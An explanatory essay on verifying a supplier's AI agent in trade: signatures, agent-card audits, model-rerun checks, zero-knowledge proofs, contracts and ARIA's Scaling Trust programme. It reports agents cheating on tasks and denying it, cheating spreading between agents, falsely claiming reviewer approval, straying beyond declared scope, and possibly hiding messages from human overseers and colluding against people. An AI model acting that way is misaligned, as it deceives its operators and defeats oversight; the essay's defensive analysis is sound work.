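These tests only partly measure what the manufacturer is worried about. An agent that cheats on a task usually lets down its own operator, whereas a supplier's agent that exaggerates the strength of a batch may be doing what its operator wants. A low cheating rate is therefore little protection against a dishonest supplier. A high rate is still a bad sign, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) draws the same conclusion in its headline.

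An agent's rate of cheating may also change when it is around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw the cheat also cheated.

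Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't much use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it.

### Who the agent is and what it may agree to

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The supplier's agent holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text of an offer. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the offer has changed.

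Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, uses signatures to protect agent cards, the documents that describe what an agent does and how to reach it. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains how this works in version 1.0:

1. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, so that the same content always produces the same text.
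2. It signs this text and attaches the signature, the name of the key, and a web address where others can find the public key.
3. The buyer's software puts the card into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A forger can follow these steps too by signing a false card and giving the address of its own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises operators to decide which signers they accept, where they get the keys, which algorithms they allow, and what happens when someone revokes a key. Signing is also optional in A2A 1.0, so a forger could omit the signature if the buyer accepts unsigned cards.

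Sometimes an agent should reveal only part of its card. Under *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard, the issuer signs a scrambled digest of each entry. The agent then shows a partner only the entries it needs, and the partner checks them against the signed digests. A supplier's agent could prove that it sells aluminium parts without listing everything else it can do.

A verified name doesn't show that the supplier will honor what its agent agrees to. To commit itself, the supplier can sign a mandate stating, for example, that the agent with a certain key may sell aluminium parts for up to $50,000 per order until March 31. If this agent passes the work to another, it signs a further mandate, which can narrow the limits but not widen them. The manufacturer's software checks every signature from the supplier's own key down to the agent that made the offer. This works as long as the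 keys stay secret and the manufacturer learns quickly of any that are exposed. If mandates expire every day, a thief has at most a day to use a stolen key.

Signatures can also remove the need to trust an agent's account of what others did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. If every approval required the reviewer's signature on that exact version of the code, such a claim would fail immediately. But the signature would still be valid if an attacker had persuaded the reviewer to approve bad code.

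### Whether the agent keeps to its job description

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together based on the capabilities each one declares on its card, without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This protects trade secrets but makes agents rely heavily on each other's cards. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* describes a registry that checks cards before listing them, but only against the A2A specification, so a false card in the right format would pass.

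The software company Red Hat built AgentTrust to test whether agents behave as their cards describe. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose card offers current weather. AgentTrust reads the card and writes three kinds of test message:

- requests that fit the card, such as the weather in Paris
- requests far outside it, such as scheduling a meeting
- near misses, such as how much snow Boston got last winter, which concerns weather but not current weather.

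Agents overstep most often when a request falls just outside what they are allowed to do. A good test for the supplier's agent might be to ask what other customers pay for the same joint.

A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1. If AgentTrust has access to the agent's logs, it also checks which tools the agent used. A reply's score drops by half if the agent used a declared tool for a request outside its card, and to zero if the agent answered a weather question from memory. If the agent uses an undeclared tool even once, its entire trust score drops to zero.

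The hardest violation to detect is when an agent uses an undeclared tool and then refuses the request, because the reply looks perfect and the violation shows only in the logs. A buyer rarely has access to the logs of a supplier it doesn't know, so AgentTrust can usually judge only the replies. A marketplace could fix this by requiring suppliers to open their logs to an independent auditor. Something like this is needed, since Red Hat cites an audit that found 12 percent of the skills on OpenClaw, a marketplace for agent add-ons, to be malicious.

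Red Hat acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's blind spots and that a hostile agent could learn to get its approval. Each test is also a single exchange, so the tests would miss an agent that misbehaves only on the tenth message. Red Hat describes the kinds of violation AgentTrust detects but gives no detection rate.

### Which model wrote the message

If the supplier charges extra because a leading model inspects its production records, it could secretly use a cheaper model and keep the difference. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes catching this by rerunning part of the work.

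A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the model, settings, random numbers, software and hardware are the same, a second run produces the same text. A validator can therefore take the prompt and most of the answer, have its own copy of the model write the next piece, and compare it with the original. In a test with Llama 3, generating a full answer of 792 tokens took 32.13 seconds, while regenerating the last 50 took 2.59 seconds.

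If the supplier used the wrong model throughout, almost any piece will reveal it. If someone altered only a few sentences, validators have to find them. Suppose an answer has k pieces, f of which are false, and q validators each check r pieces at random. The chance that at least one validator finds a false piece is

P(detect) = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q,

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r pieces out of k. With 20 pieces, two of them false, five validators that check three pieces each will detect the change about 81 percent of the time.

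However, those five validators together rerun 15 pieces, or about 594 tokens, which takes around 30 seconds of computing at the speeds Chong and colleagues measured. A single validator could rerun the whole answer in 32 seconds and be certain of finding the change. The method therefore saves a lot of computing when it only has to catch a swapped model, but much less when it has to catch small edits. Validators could probably work faster by running the finished text through the model in one pass, since models process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

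The conditions are hard for strangers to meet. Small rounding differences between two types of chip can change a token and everything after it. The validator also needs the full prompt, which might include the supplier's lowest acceptable price. It needs a copy of the model too, and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't release copies of their best models. Even if everything matches, what the declared model wrote may still be false.

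Secure hardware avoids the need to share the prompt. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip computes a digest of the program and model in that area and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in. The buyer checks the signature and compares the digest with the one it expected. This step is called attestation.

The buyer then has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. The supplier could try to break in itself, since it has the chip in its own building and can take as long as it likes. ARIA, the British research agency behind the Scaling Trust programme, cites researchers who used an ion beam to extract secrets from a chip's memory. ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but less secure than cryptography. It advises using the hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography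 for high-stakes tasks that are simple or worth the extra computing.

### Whether a claim is true

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 lets someone prove that they know a secret number. In a small example, every result is the remainder after division by 23. The supplier's secret is x = 7, and it has published y = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

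1. The supplier picks a random number, r = 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The supplier sends s = r + cx = 25. It can shorten this to 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The buyer checks that 2ˢ = t × yᶜ. The left side is 8, and the right side is 16 × 13³, which also leaves 8.

Anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same t can calculate x from the answers. So someone who doesn't know x can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and gets caught 10 times out of 11. Real systems use numbers so large that cheating almost never works. The buyer learns nothing about x, because it could have invented the exchange itself by picking s and c first and then calculating a t that fits.

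More elaborate proofs can cover any calculation a program can do. For example, the supplier could prove that a certain laboratory signed its result for this batch, and that the figure is between the required 40 and 50 kilonewtons, without revealing the figure. A check this simple is practical. Proving that a language model ran correctly takes vastly more computing, and Chong and colleagues called it infeasible with 2025 methods.

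A proof about the joints would be valid even if the laboratory had signed a false figure, as in the Sapa case. A testing machine that signed its own readings would remove one opportunity for fraud, but a supplier could still put a stronger piece of metal in the machine. ARIA is funding research on this gap between data and objects, including how an agent could verify that a manufacturing process happened as claimed.

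The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch on November 9, 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, works on almost exactly this problem. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier but can't check a candidate's claims about production, emissions and finances because the records are confidential. CCTI plans to bind each record to its source and then use zero-knowledge proofs to combine the records into evidence. A supplier that lied about its carbon footprint would then need its electricity meter readings, fuel invoices and production records all to match the false figure. CCTI hypothesizes that agents with such proofs can reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, could not, but it has no results yet.

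### Whether it will keep a promise

A contract can make it expensive for a supplier to break a promise, even though nobody can prove in advance what the supplier will do. In an ARIA-funded project, Samuele Marro and colleagues had language-model agents negotiate agreements and then write them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it under set conditions. The code can have bugs, and the program can't test the quality of a joint itself, so it has to rely on a report, such as a signed laboratory result. Marro's claim in an interview with ARIA that such enforcement is impossible to undermine is therefore too strong.

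How large a deposit the supplier must put up depends on how often someone checks. If cheap metal saves the supplier G per batch, the manufacturer tests a fraction d of the batches, and a failed test costs the supplier its deposit D, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

d × D ≥ G.

If cheating saves $5,000 and the manufacturer tests one batch in ten, the deposit has to be at least $50,000. If the laboratory wrongly fails 2 percent of the good batches it tests, an honest supplier loses an average of $100 per batch, which it will presumably add to the price.

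| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | The holder of a known key sent exactly this message | Whether someone stole the key, and whether the message is true |
| Signed mandate | The supplier authorized deals of this kind | Whether this deal is a good one |
| Agent card | What the operator claims the agent does | Whether the claim is true |
| AgentTrust | The agent kept to its card in the tests | Longer conversations, and hidden use of tools if there are no logs |
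| Rerunning the model | The declared model wrote this text from this prompt | Whether the text is true |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran, if the chip is intact | Whether the program and its inputs are any good |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The statement follows from the signed data | Whether the data match the world |
| Deposit in a smart contract | A breach that comes to light costs the supplier money | Whether anyone will notice the breach |

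### Pact, a language for deals between strangers

These checks are useful only once both sides agree on a procedure that each has reason to follow. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026), from the Basis Research Institute, presents a language for writing and analyzing such procedures.

Pact extends choreographic programming. Like the system of Bollig and colleagues, choreographic programming turns one script for a whole exchange into a separate program for each side, so that the programs can't deadlock. But in a sale, an ordinary script fixes how the seller sets its price and when the buyer accepts, and a self-interested agent may have no reason to comply.

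Pact therefore adds three kinds of instruction. One marks a decision an agent is free to make, such as what price to ask. Another lists what an agent cares about, such as quality. The third marks a fact neither side controls, such as how good the product turns out to be. With these, the script describes a game that either side can analyze before it agrees to play. The agents declare what they value but not how much, since no sensible negotiator would reveal that honestly. Each side adds its own beliefs about the other.

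Gopinathan and colleagues tried this on the sale of a book whose quality only the seller knows. Their program finds each side's strategy by having it simulate the other side simulating it, and so on to a chosen depth. At the shallowest level, the buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality and so accepts it more readily. A seller that anticipates this asks for a high price whatever the quality. As the reasoning gets deeper, the price influences the buyer less and less.

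The result resembles the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose a sound batch of metal costs $70,000 to make and is worth $100,000 to the manufacturer, while a bad one costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. If half of all batches are sound and the manufacturer can't tell which, it should pay at most the average value, $60,000. Suppliers of sound metal would lose money at that price, so only bad batches remain, and the manufacturer should pay at most $20,000 for those. Honest suppliers therefore gain a lot by being easy to check.

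Pact is at an early stage. The experiment covers one simple game with simulated players and no language models. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet formally defined what Pact programs mean or proved that the translation into games is correct. They plan to add tools that check whether a procedure rewards honesty.

### Secure coordination with misaligned agents

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million to develop tools like these. Its central thesis is that agents can act for people only if they are aligned with those people's wishes, intelligent, and able to coordinate. ARIA argues that researchers can work on coordination separately and make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

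The thesis is convincing when "trust" has the meaning that cryptographers and security engineers give it, which is largely how ARIA told applicants it uses the word. Checking a signature works the same way whatever the sender intends. A contract that releases payment only for a signed laboratory result protects the manufacturer from a supplier's agent that lies about having tested the batch.

The case for these checks is weaker when the bad agent is one's own. Suppose the manufacturer's agent agrees to pay $90 each for joints that are worth $30. Every check passes, because the signatures are valid, the price is within the agent's mandate, and the smart contract pays as agreed, but the manufacturer has still overpaid. It might have been able to renegotiate an ordinary contract, but a smart contract can be impossible to stop. A supplier's agent can also mislead without saying anything false,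 for instance by proving that one batch was excellent and not mentioning the other nine.

Misaligned agents could use the same tools against people. ARIA expects agents to be able to hide messages from human oversight, and it lists collusion against humans among the programme's risks. Suppliers' agents currently have to rely on the fear of retaliation to hold together a cartel that keeps prices high, but they wouldn't need to if they could bind themselves to it with an unbreakable contract.

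Coordination and alignment also overlap in ARIA's plan. One planned component turns a user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, and the thesis includes the question of how to avoid losing control if the resulting goal is wrong. So the tools can limit the harm a bad agent does to the other side, but someone still has to make sure an agent's deals serve its own principal.

ARIA intends to test the idea in its Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organizations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA originally planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. It has published an initial specification and is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. Agents will get one score for completing tasks and another for following their security policies, which matters because an agent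 could be perfectly secure by doing nothing. Some teams will compete only to make other agents break their policies.

This should produce much better evidence about hostile agents than the experiments with scripted partners, because the attackers can adapt. But a season without a successful attack would show only that these teams, competing for these prizes, didn't find one, and criminals may have more time and more to gain.

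### When a signature scheme weakens

People also trust cryptography because it has survived attacks, but a flaw can go unnoticed for decades. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on different mathematics and are not affected.

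Two days later, The New York Times reported that the weakness concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*. This family of methods protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, adds that neither company has said which curves are affected, though the Ethereum Foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure.

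Many signatures in use today rely on elliptic curves. They work much like Schnorr's method, with points on a curve in place of powers of 2, and they are secure only if nobody can calculate the private key x from the public key y. Someone who could calculate the supplier's private key could sign false offers and mandates that pass every check, and with the laboratory's key they could approve any metal. A forger could also backdate documents, so an old certificate would prove little unless someone had stored a copy safely before the attack became possible.

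Many zero-knowledge proofs on the Ethereum blockchain also rely on an elliptic curve, BN254, and someone who broke it could make false statements pass verification. Secure chips often sign with elliptic curves too, and a key inside a chip is harder to replace than one in software.

The remedy is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do for their own systems by the middle of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. The manufacturer needs to add the new signatures and also stop its software from accepting the old kind, which a forger would otherwise use. The most urgent keys to replace are those that sign mandates and laboratory results, because a forger with one of them could make any number of false orders look genuine.
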